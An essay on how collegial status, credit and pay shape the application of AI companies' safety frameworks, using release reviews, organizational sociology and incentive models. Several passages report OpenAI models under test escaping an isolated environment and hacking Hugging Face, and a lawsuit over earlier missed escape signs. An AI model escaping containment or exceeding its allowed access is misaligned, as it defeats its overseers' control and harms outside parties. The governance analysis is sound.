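# Social incentives among AI researchers and the limits of written safety rules

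## What AI companies' safety rules say and what they assume about people

AI companies govern their most dangerous work partly through written safety rules, which may be company policies, internal procedures or laws. Such a rule might list the tests that a new AI model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT) must go through before customers can use it, or name the person who may approve its release. The people who apply the rules also have careers, friends at work and a reputation among their colleagues. Organizational sociologists, who study how people behave inside organizations, have spent decades examining what happens when these interests conflict with the rules. AI companies have had rules of this kind only since 2023, and governments have already begun to base laws on them.

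### The main kinds of rule

The central text is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more did so later. According to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty that promised one had not.

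Nine of those twelve frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger stronger safeguards or a pause. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. A 2026 rewrite loosened that commitment.

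A safety framework has no effect until someone applies it to a particular model, usually in a review before release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now holds several such reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's employees and use by the public, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The company also wants structured safety documentation before any large training run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes that as an aspiration for now.

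Internal reporting policies cover what happens when an employee thinks someone has broken the rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or by name, and they can choose who receives the report. One option is an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The company promises to investigate, to update its board every quarter and to protect the person who reported. The channel helps only if an employee recognizes the breach and would rather report it than avoid conflict.

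California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still unclear what legally counts as a violation. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, November 2026, "New York RAISE Act").

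The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The commitments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* include adopting a framework, setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed, sending regulators a report on a model before it goes on the market, and reporting serious incidents. Signatories also commit to defining responsibility for risk at every level of the organization and to promoting "a healthy risk culture", which comes closer than most legal duties to addressing how staff treat one another.

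Under all of these laws, each company writes its own framework, and one company can end up with two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

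### One model on its way through a framework

OpenAI's model Astra is a useful example because it reached the company's highest threshold. The Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turning them into working attacks without human help.

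The staff who test the model make the first decisions. They run evaluations with cutoff scores fixed in advance, and a high enough score suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. A low score is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because better tools or a cleverer setup might bring out abilities that the first attempt missed. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The tester has to know how to get the most out of the model and has to want to, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a model lacks an ability or its testers stopped early. She also has to be willing to record a result that will delay the work of people she knows.

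Somebody must then decide whether the results show that the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes this as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The main advisers are the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and can ask for more tests or stronger protections. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. On September 1, after further evaluations, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to be designated Critical.

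Members of such a panel need enough expertise to weigh conflicting evidence and must prefer the right answer to the convenient one. A member with doubts also has to voice them in front of fellow leaders, some of whom may run the teams that would have to wait. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule that out, which makes it easier to object, since a doubter does not first have to prove that the danger is real.

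The next decision is what protection is enough. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra pending stricter security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. That month, with Astra still on hold, it announced that it would rewrite the framework. People who draft a standard in those conditions know which model cannot proceed without it, and so do the engineers who must declare that the model now meets it. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, openly acknowledged that the delay holds up staff. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying of the time until training runs met the new requirements, "that's how long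 people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

In the final step, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the advisory group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The leaders rely heavily on the information in the recommendation. If each person who passed the evidence upward softened it a little, the leaders base their decision on a milder version than the testers saw. They must also be prepared to reject a release that much of the company has worked towards.

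Anthropic's version 3.0 has a similar chain, in which internal experts draft a risk report, separate internal reviewers criticize it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear afterwards, but they must also give their approval when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Few frameworks are this explicit. Stelling and colleagues assessed all twelve and found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

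Astra is evidence that these rules can constrain a company. OpenAI stopped work on a valuable model for weeks, and it later held back another version, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the August pause followed a public embarrassment in July, when OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is much harder to know whether the same people would have made the same decisions without such an incident.

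### Formal and informal organization

Advisory groups, sign-offs and reporting lines belong to the formal organization, the positions and procedures that a company writes down. The informal organization is the friendships, habits, favours and reputations that develop among people who work together. For example, an office's written procedure may be to report every computer problem to the help desk, while everyone actually asks the man in accounts who is good with printers.

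A company's informal organization is harder for outsiders to observe than its formal one, which they can read about in documents. A dispute over OpenAI's outside assessors illustrates this. In November 2026 the company gave staff from four research organizations limited inside access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging tool employees use, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI answered that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees.

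Much of what people do in the informal organization is a response to social incentives, which are rewards or penalties that come from other people's esteem, trust, company or disapproval. For example, a dinner guest may eat overcooked fish without complaint because the host is watching, even though no one is paying the guest and no rule requires it. A bonus is not a social incentive, but the two are hard to separate at work because colleagues' good opinion often affects who gets the bonus.

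Status is a person's standing in the eyes of colleagues. It affects whose work gets funding and whose objections get a hearing. Most people have seen colleagues ignore a new employee's suggestion, then agree when the head of department made the same one. The same thing can happen in a safety review. Even if a framework gives every reviewer the same right to object, colleagues may take some reviewers' objections much more seriously than others'.

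The people who draft these policies consider social ties, at least for outsiders. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, external reviewers may not have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at the company, or share a home with them. The reviewing organization should also have reputational reasons to be candid. Internal reviewers need only be "separate", even though they see the people who wrote the risk report in the workplace.

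### Competition between companies

Rivalry between AI companies also discourages caution, but it acts on the firm as a whole. Anthropic says in its policy that if one developer paused for safety while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI made a related complaint in December 2026, arguing that its own pause in training had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not tell whether other laboratories kept comparable standards (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Its leaders proposed common standards so that the more careful companies would not fall behind.

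When a tester writes up her results, competition between companies affects her mostly through the people around her, such as a manager who has promised a launch date, or friends on another team who will remember that she held them up while a competitor shipped. If she owns shares in the company, it also affects her more directly. In this way, pressure on the company creates social incentives for its employees. Those incentives can remain even when the competitive pressure eases. If every laboratory accepted common standards, pausing would put a company at less of a disadvantage, but the tester would still have to tell people she eats lunch with that their work must wait.

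### Three ways for a rule to fail

A written safety rule can fail because it is so badly written that staff could follow it to the letter and still cause harm, or because nobody enforces it. It can also fail because it ignores how colleagues affect one another. Even when a rule is clear and someone is ready to enforce it, people may keep quiet if speaking up or making the decision it requires would lose them their colleagues' respect. The question is how much of the danger comes from this last failure, and whether better rules can reduce it.

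The Hugging Face incident has drawn explanations of all three sorts. OpenAI treated it as a problem of inadequate rules, acknowledging that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough and beginning to rewrite its framework. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in effect blamed poor enforcement when he sued the company in November 2026 under the state's law on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of models escaping their test environment while it assured the public of constant oversight.

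*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta as also blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". This sounds like the third failure, but a culture of growth could just as well consist of instructions from the top. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. Choosing between these accounts would require knowing whether anyone at OpenAI noticed an early sign, whom they told, and how those people responded.

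## Why every safety rule depends on the judgment of those who apply it

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI notices an early sign of a model getting out of its test environment, perhaps one odd line in a log. Company policy may require her to report any containment failure, but she still has to decide whether the line indicates one or is an ordinary bug. Whoever wrote the policy had never seen that line, so she has a good deal of discretion, meaning the judgment that a rule leaves to the person who applies it.

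A general argument leads from examples like this to the conclusion that social incentives can affect any safety rule:

1. A rule can only refer to conditions that its authors could describe in advance.
2. The decisive questions about safety, such as whether the evidence is good enough, need discretion.
3. People use their discretion under the eyes of colleagues and superiors.
4. So the outcome depends on incentives that the rule does not mention.

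There are decent objections at every step, and most of them amount to proposals for writing better rules.

### Cases the authors did not foresee

Engineers meet this problem when they write specifications for machines. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) ask what AI developers could learn from older disasters. They note that testers check a product under conditions somebody has anticipated, such as fog for a self-driving car. One of their examples is a machine learning model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients. It used the cost of each patient's healthcare to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried explicitly about bias, but they did not foresee that the cost figures would introduce it.

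A drafter can get around this by naming an outcome instead of listing conditions. A rule against releasing any model that gives serious help to a bioweapons program covers kinds of help nobody has thought of yet. *Regulatory Overload* (Hale, Borys and Adams, 2011) recommends outcome rules wherever possible, partly because regulators who try to prescribe every action keep adding new rules to old ones. Studies of complex technologies such as nuclear power and railways have found that having so many rules makes them less effective.

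The first premise is too strong, because a broad rule does cover cases its writers never imagined. But somebody then has to decide what counts as serious help, so a company that replaces a detailed rule with a broad one gives its reviewers more discretion.

### Bright lines and automatic triggers

A bright-line rule can reduce that discretion by relying on a plain fact. A police officer enforcing a speed limit needs a radar gun and doesn't have to judge whether the driver was being careful. AI law already has a few bright lines, such as the revenue cutoff and the 72-hour reporting deadline in New York's RAISE Act. But a company's revenue doesn't indicate whether its models are safe, and the deadline applies only once someone has decided that an event was a critical safety incident.

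A numerical limit in a safety rule achieves little if the people it restricts also supply the measurements. Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, studied rule violations among road maintenance workers, whose safety rules covered their exposure to vibration. According to DCHAS's *SSJC Sept 15 Catching them at it* (2020), a set of discussion slides about the study, workers estimated their exposure after the fact, which let them finish jobs they would otherwise have had to leave. Their managers ignored this because they would otherwise have had to reschedule the work.

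Requiring a number still does some good, because a false figure on a form is a specific act by a specific person, and an inspector can catch it more easily than an overly generous opinion. But much of what matters in a release decision can't be reduced to a figure. A panel may have to weigh reassuring test scores against a specialist's distrust of the tests and a near miss from the previous month, with no accepted formula for combining them.

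An automatic trigger goes further than a bright line because nobody has to act on it. A fuse blows regardless of what the household is doing. A company could similarly set training to stop when a model's score on a dangerous task passes a cutoff. At OpenAI, by contrast, a high score only sends the question to a panel. An automatic trigger would bypass the panel when the pressure to continue is probably greatest. That advantage may make it the best available answer to the argument that every safety rule depends on judgment.

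A rule that automatically halts a training run when a test result crosses a cutoff moves discretion to other points in the process. People choose the test and the cutoff beforehand, testers decide how hard to push the model, and someone has the authority to restart the run afterwards. If the rule halts runs too often, people may disable it, as they sometimes do with oversensitive smoke alarms. Companies can also revise their commitments, as Anthropic did when it loosened its promise to pause.

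### Colleagues, superiors and outsiders

Some people would decide the same way whether or not anyone was watching, and others break rules simply because they benefit. In *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, Gill reviewed 254 publications and sorted their explanations by whether people broke rules for constructive or destructive reasons, and whether they did so by their own choice or under the influence of others. Management researchers have mostly stressed individual choice, while criminologists and sociologists have stressed socialization. Gill thinks the two groups have ignored each other and should study mixed motives.

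This literature has a relevant gap. Gill's review covers only intentional violations of formal rules, so it would leave out a safety reviewer who is a little too ready to call the evidence sufficient, because she hasn't violated anything.

Two anecdotes in *Safety in Context* (2025), the National Academies' record of a workshop on AI risk, describe people who changed how they worked because they were being watched or because others had more power. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University told of students in an AI-based surgical training program who performed unnaturally because they feared the system would record their mistakes. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than others on their team, and so had to compromise on methods they thought important.

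To reduce pressure from colleagues, the company could give the decision to an outsider, who can refuse a release without facing disappointed engineers the next morning. But an outsider has colleagues and superiors of her own, and perhaps a client who may not hire her again. She also relies on insiders for much of what she knows.

According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. The regulators did not work for Boeing, but they were weighing an argument that Boeing had prepared. Outsiders are in a much better position when they can run their own tests, and may add little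 if they can only read the company's report.

### How much the incentives matter

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if people use discretion in front of colleagues who want a particular answer, they may still give the right one. OpenAI designated Astra Critical even though its staff had strong reasons to want a different result. The argument shows how social incentives could affect the outcome, but not how strongly. Presumably the effect is small when the evidence is overwhelming and larger when reasonable people could disagree, as will often be the case for release decisions near a capability threshold.

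A rule can also address incentives directly, for example by paying people to be careful, but Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned at the National Academies workshop that this can backfire. Staff who are rewarded for having no accidents have a reason not to report the ones that happen. Companies can still try to improve the incentives, but designers have to foresee the new behavior that each new reward brings, which is the difficulty the argument began with.

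### Gouldner's gypsum plant

The same rule can work well in one place and do nothing in another, depending on what the people under it think of it. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied this between 1948 and 1951 at a plant of the General Gypsum Company. Burawoy (1982) retells the story in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*. Under a manager known as Old Doug, the plant had few rules and seldom enforced them. After he died in 1948, his successor, Peel, brought in new rules, formal discipline and closer supervision, and stopped injured workers from recuperating in the sample room. Gouldner distinguished three patterns of bureaucracy: mock, punishment-centered and representative. Each has different implications for a checklist that staff must complete before releasing an AI model.

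The plant's ban on smoking was a mock rule, which everyone ignored except when the safety inspector visited. Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy* adds that such rules usually come from higher up and mean nothing to managers or workers. A release checklist would be a mock rule if everyone at the company regarded it as paperwork for a regulator. Staff would probably complete every form, but late and hastily, and take more care just before each audit. A researcher who insisted on doing every item properly would seem a bit odd to her colleagues. Sociologists call this kind of lasting gap between policy and work "decoupling".

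Punishment-centered rules are those that one side imposes on the other, such as the plant's rule against absenteeism, which the miners successfully resisted. If managers used a release checklist to assign blame, staff would give vague answers to protect themselves. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) describes a similar problem at a company that was proud of its new quality certificate. Engineers wrote the procedures, and employees had to sign them like contracts. Management said this created an audit trail, but employees thought their superiors were covering themselves, and secret workarounds flourished. More punishment may not help, since Gill notes that disciplining rule breakers is often ineffective.

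The plant's safety rules were representative, meaning that managers and workers agreed on them and that enforcement relied more on education than punishment. In the hopeful case, a release checklist would work the same way. Testers and product staff would write it together, and they would respond to a blank box by discussing what went wrong. People might then answer more honestly, even when the answer was awkward.

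The gypsum workers' safety rules protected their own bodies, but most of the people a dangerous model could harm don't work at the company that built it. Safety rules for AI may therefore not fit the representative pattern as naturally. Burawoy also doubts that managers and workers share enough interests for that pattern to spread far in a firm that faces competition. He argues that they might agree on safety rules, but that managers would be much less willing to give up control over how work is organized. A release checklist involves both safety and control over work, because it affects when the product ships.

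Burawoy also doubts that Peel's arrival explains the crackdown at the plant. The company had begun installing $1.5 million worth of new machinery shortly before Old Doug died, and competition had increased after the war. If he is right, a checklist that staff once supported could become a source of conflict when a rival pulls ahead, even if its wording and the management stay the same. Adler and Borys are more optimistic. They think a rule's design can itself cause or prevent conflict, so a company has some control over whether its checklist causes conflict.

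### Rules as limits and rules as working knowledge

In *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), the safety researchers Andrew Hale and David Borys describe a similar division in the research on workplace safety rules published since 1986. In one view, rules are fixed limits that experts and managers impose on workers, and violations are bad behavior that managers should suppress. In the other, rules are working knowledge that the workers, who are the experts, keep revising to suit local conditions, and competence largely means knowing how to adapt a rule to the case at hand.

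*The fog of work*, by Hartley, Dainty and colleagues, summarizes the drawbacks of both rules imposed from above and rules that workers develop themselves. Rules from above help novices and suit the few prohibitions that nobody should ever break because the consequences are extreme, but they work badly for anomalies and can encourage a culture of blame. Rules that workers develop work better in messy situations, but they are hard for newcomers to use and for auditors to check. Workers also risk sticking to a procedure when they should adapt it, or adapting it and making things worse.

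Hartley and colleagues studied how people in healthcare, construction and logistics combine safety rules with their own judgment. They held 30 interviews or similar meetings in each industry, and an ethnographer spent 25 days in each organization. Controlled environments relied more on rules from above, while changeable ones gave expert workers more freedom. Delivery drivers, for instance, combined their official training in lifting with experience and tips from colleagues. Whether a worker asked for help with a heavy object depended on whether a colleague was close by and free. This safety decision therefore depended on not wanting to bother someone, though that may also just be common sense.

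Testing frontier AI models seems a clear case of work in a changeable environment, which favors letting the testers revise their own rules. But outsiders need to be able to check those rules. When OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework while Astra was on hold, observers could see this as experts updating their working knowledge after an incident, or as a company adjusting a limit that was in its way. Hale and Borys suggest a system for managing rules that draws on both views and centers on monitoring and adaptation. For an AI company, that might mean revising a framework on a regular schedule and recording the reasons, so that fewer revisions happen while a particular model is waiting for approval.

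### When exact obedience stops the work

Working to rule is a form of protest in which employees do exactly what the rules require. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, it is effective because the rules that managers and union leaders have agreed on are usually so far from the realities of the job that following them scrupulously slows production drastically. If so, workplaces normally keep running because employees depart from the rules, and their managers must know it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rules completely describe safe work.

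Someone who favors strict rules can answer that these were simply bad rules, and sometimes that is surely right. When the danger is severe, a rule may also be meant to slow work down, and a review that delays a hazardous model by a month has not failed.

An AI company might require a full set of safety tests after every change to a model. But engineers may make many small changes in a week, and a reviewer who insisted on the full set each time would stop development without making anyone much safer. So the company exempts minor changes, and someone has to decide which changes are minor. That person will usually be right, but after a few hundred harmless exemptions, anyone would find it hard to spot a dangerous change, and the engineers will have come to expect approval.

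Another worry in the slides on the road maintenance study is that a gap between rules and reality can undermine workers' trust in rules generally. An employee who has watched everyone ignore a pointless requirement may trust an important one less.

### What formal rules are good for

Adler and Borys found mixed research on how employees respond to formal procedures. In a study of an electronics firm and a radio station, more written rules were associated with more absence and stress. Many other studies found that formal rules made jobs less confusing, and among physicians and forest rangers they were associated with higher job satisfaction. Adler and Borys think the effect depends on the type of rule. Coercive procedures force effort out of reluctant people, while enabling ones help willing people do the job well.

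Adler and Borys use a photocopier as their model for an enabling procedure. In the 1970s Xerox's machines became so complicated that people would walk away from a paper jam. The company redesigned them so that users could see how they worked and fix jams themselves. A written procedure can give its users similar help by including the reasons behind it and good examples. At one organization that Adler and Borys studied, design teams competed to get their documents into the next edition of the manual as examples for others. A release checklist could likewise include the reason for each test and the best report so far. Most of this research measured attitudes, not accidents, so it is better evidence that staff would use such a checklist than that releases would be safer.

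Checklists also preserve lessons that people would otherwise forget. Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", meaning that people often adopt a precaution only after a disaster. But they are wary of safety rituals that nobody has shown to work, and a long checklist can easily become one.

The main advantage of a rule for junior staff is that it lets them challenge a senior colleague without claiming to know better. It is much easier to say "The policy requires a second run" than "I don't trust your result." Valentine's data scientists might have kept their methods if they had had a rule to cite. Gouldner saw that workers, too, pressed for rules that bound their supervisors, for example on safety. This favors bright-line rules, despite their faults. An employee can quote a requirement for two independent tests, but if the rule only requires "adequate"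 testing, she has to argue about what is adequate with someone whose opinion carries more weight.

If a company had no formal rules, status would probably matter even more. Jo Freeman argued this in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from around 1970 that Jacobin reprinted in 2019. She drew on the women's liberation movement, where many groups tried to do without leaders or structure, and maintained that such groups end up with hidden hierarchies. A group can choose whether to have a formal structure, but Freeman thought that an informal one would develop regardless and provide the basis for an elite. Members outside the elite then cannot limit its power, because officially the elite does not exist.

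In a passage that appears in FLOSS Manuals' *Collaborative Futures*, Freeman says that formal rules usually don't abolish the informal structure, but that they hinder it from having "predominant control" and give people some means of attacking it. If an AI company abolished its review panel and trusted good people to speak up, the decision about which models to release would pass to whoever the chief executive happened to listen to, and a worried employee might not know whom to approach.

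The introduction to a 1984 edition of *The tyranny of structurelessness* reports that critics within the movement, such as Cathy Levine, saw a return to stifling bureaucracy. Freeman made an exception for consciousness-raising groups, where women met to talk about their own lives. A company could similarly let researchers discuss early ideas however they like, but require a named person to approve each release and put the reasons in writing.

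## How status, credit and pay direct what AI researchers work on

The person who approves a release relies on work that researchers did weeks or months earlier. Those researchers chose which weaknesses to look for, how often to repeat a test, and whether to investigate an odd result. Written safety rules give little guidance on these choices, which probably depend a good deal on what earns a researcher credit.

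### Recognition for being first

The sociologist Robert Merton set out the classic account of credit in science in 1957. A scientist who discovers something has to publish it, and then anyone can use it. She can't charge them, so her main return is other scientists' recognition that she discovered it first. Whoever discovers it second gets very little. Newton and Leibniz fought for years over who had invented calculus, and Merton thought such disputes had more to do with how scientists are rewarded than with vanity.

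Merton connected these rewards to four norms, which *The reward system of science* (2017) lists as universalism, communism, disinterestedness and organized skepticism. Roughly, scientists should judge a claim without regard to who made it, share what they find, put knowledge before personal gain, and doubt results until someone has checked them. Most recognition goes to discoverers, although in theory it goes to people who follow all four norms. People who check discoveries do necessary work for little reward.

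The same imbalance may exist in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded this small pilot sample alone, and the margin of error allows for as many as 28% of alignment papers citing such a check. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations seriously, but that takes an author an afternoon, while a replication can take someone else months. The pilot can't show that a lack of credit explains the missing checks, because outsiders often can't access the models they would need to test.

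### What earns credit inside an AI company

Merton's system depends on publication. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned research into products. If a researcher's best result stays secret, only the few colleagues who know about it can give her credit for it, so their opinion matters more to her than it would at a university.

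French-Owen (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, gives a mostly admiring account of his year at the company, where he helped build Codex, its coding agent. He writes that OpenAI has historically promoted people for having good ideas and carrying them out, and that skill at office politics matters less there than it might elsewhere. He adds that researchers mostly choose their own problems, so if people consider a problem boring or already solved, "it probably won't get worked on".

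A lot of safety work is boring, such as rerunning a test when everyone thinks they know the answer or reading logs that are almost certainly fine. A researcher who finds nothing unexpected has no discovery to take credit for.

Launches are much more exciting. Codex took seven weeks from the first lines of code to release. French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to work on it, stayed until 11 or midnight most nights, and was one of five people up until 4 a.m. before the launch. He calls it one of the highlights of his career. Nothing in his account suggests that the team skipped a safety step. But if a reviewer had asked in week six for two more weeks of testing, the request would have gone to exhausted people who were very proud of what they were about to finish.

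Some measures of success come from outside the research itself. French-Owen says the Codex team measured everything in paying subscribers, and the company paid close attention to what people said about it on Twitter. He also says nearly every other cost is negligible next to that of GPUs, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. An ambitious researcher therefore needs a large allocation of computing power, which is presumably also a sign of how much her superiors value her work.

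AI researchers also compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems with published scores. Navaie argues that benchmarks and the rewards for novelty and quick publication favor good average performance over protection against rare disasters. A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent in most of the field, but a safety researcher needs to know what happened in the other 0.1% of cases.

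A company's review process can influence which topics researchers choose before they submit anything for review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company reviewed publications through an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments had more to do with appearances than with rigor. Researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should start the project at all. A former researcher at the company also said that claims about how good AI would become faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous recollections, but it is plausible that researchers drop projects this way, and there would be no record of a refusal because the paper would never be written.

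Pay has a similar effect when employees own shares, since a successful launch can make them all richer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that the AI community spreads the belief that people without equity in a leading company will have no economic leverage in the future. She thinks this helps explain why so much talent goes to a few laboratories. Employees who believe this have an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with their employer.

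### Dividing ten half-days

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when an employer can measure only part of what it wants. The employer pays a worker *αx + β*, where *x* is her measured performance, *α* is the bonus per unit of *x*, and *β* is a fixed sum. She can divide her effort among tasks however she likes, and how burdensome she finds the work depends only on her total effort.

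In their model, unlike most earlier ones of this kind, the worker is happy to put in a certain amount of effort for a flat wage, and up to that point she will divide it as the employer asks. A bonus for one task changes this, because every hour she spends on anything else now costs her money. If nobody can measure the other task, she stops doing it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the rest of the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus (*α* = 0). In their example of home renovation, homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are infuriating. A possible reason, based on the model, is that a builder might finish on time by being less careful about everything the homeowner can't easily check.

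Suppose a researcher at an AI company works ten half-days a week. A required safety checklist takes one. She spends some of the others on output, meaning results her colleagues can count, and the rest on care, which includes rereading logs and looking for dull explanations of exciting results. Nobody else can tell how much care she has taken.

If she didn't value care herself, any credit for output would lead her to spend nine half-days on output, one on the checklist and none on care. Giving her credit for extra checklist items wouldn't help, because it would give her another reason to spend time on something other than care. Most researchers have more conscience than that, so suppose her first half-day of care is worth 5 points to her, the second 4, the third 3, the fourth 2, and any more nothing. She takes care as long as the next half-day of it is worth more to her than the credit she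 would get for spending that time on output.

| Situation | Output | Checklist | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for output | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Modest credit (2.5 points per half-day) | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Strong credit (4.5 points per half-day) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Modest credit, fixed launch date, longer checklist | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The last row matters most for anyone writing a safety rule. The company has lengthened the checklist to three half-days, but the researcher still has to deliver six half-days of output by the launch date, so the extra time can only come from care. She is as conscientious as before, but she now spends a third as much time looking for problems that aren't on the list. If she could let the launch slip, she would take the two half-days from output instead and keep all three for care. A company that adds to its checklist should therefore also move its deadlines, although this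 is harder in practice.

The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that care and output compete for time, though sometimes they help each other. A researcher who keeps careful records may find bugs sooner and so produce more results, in which case the bonus for output should be stronger under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Their evidence also comes from other kinds of work. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit bonus, while franchisees kept at least 90% of sales. These findings support the model's predictions about contracts, but they don't show how much care AI researchers give up for credit.

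Another difficulty in applying the model to social incentives is that an employer can eliminate bonuses but can't stop colleagues from admiring whoever shipped the last product. Flat salaries would therefore help less in a laboratory where people work mainly for esteem.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another remedy, dividing the jobs so that one worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest. A separate safety team follows this logic, since its members don't have to choose between care and the next launch. But they still need computing power and attention from people who are judged on launches.

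### Rivalry and misconduct among scientists

There is better evidence about how competition affects university scientists. *Scientists behaving badly* (Martinson, Anderson and de Vries, 2005) surveyed scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health and asked them to report anonymously on their own conduct over the previous three years. The survey received 3,247 usable replies, from 52% of the mid-career scientists approached and 43% of the early-career scientists.

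Only 0.3% admitted to falsifying data, but a third admitted to at least one of the ten most serious kinds of misbehavior on the list. About 15% said they had changed a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder, and more than a quarter admitted to inadequate record keeping. In a fuller analysis the following year, Martinson and colleagues found that scientists who felt their field treated them unfairly were more likely to report misbehavior.

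The survey can't show whether unfair treatment leads scientists to cut corners, because those who have already cut corners have a motive to see the system as unfair. Many scientists also didn't reply, and those who had behaved worst may have been the least willing to reply.

Anderson and colleagues held focus groups with 51 early- and mid-career scientists for *The perverse effects of competition on scientists' work and relationships* (2007). The participants blamed competition for careless work, secrecy about methods and interference with peer review. Some also described scientists who deliberately made their own work harder for others to use. Focus groups can bring out such accounts but don't reliably show how common the behavior is, and 51 people can't represent American science.

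Both studies looked at university researchers some twenty years ago, so their percentages aren't reliable estimates for AI companies. The pattern is still useful. Outright fraud was rare, but small compromises under pressure were fairly common, and these would be hard to detect in a release review.

### The AI safety community

Many people who work on AI safety also belong to a community outside their employer. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied this community through its web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing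 knowledge.

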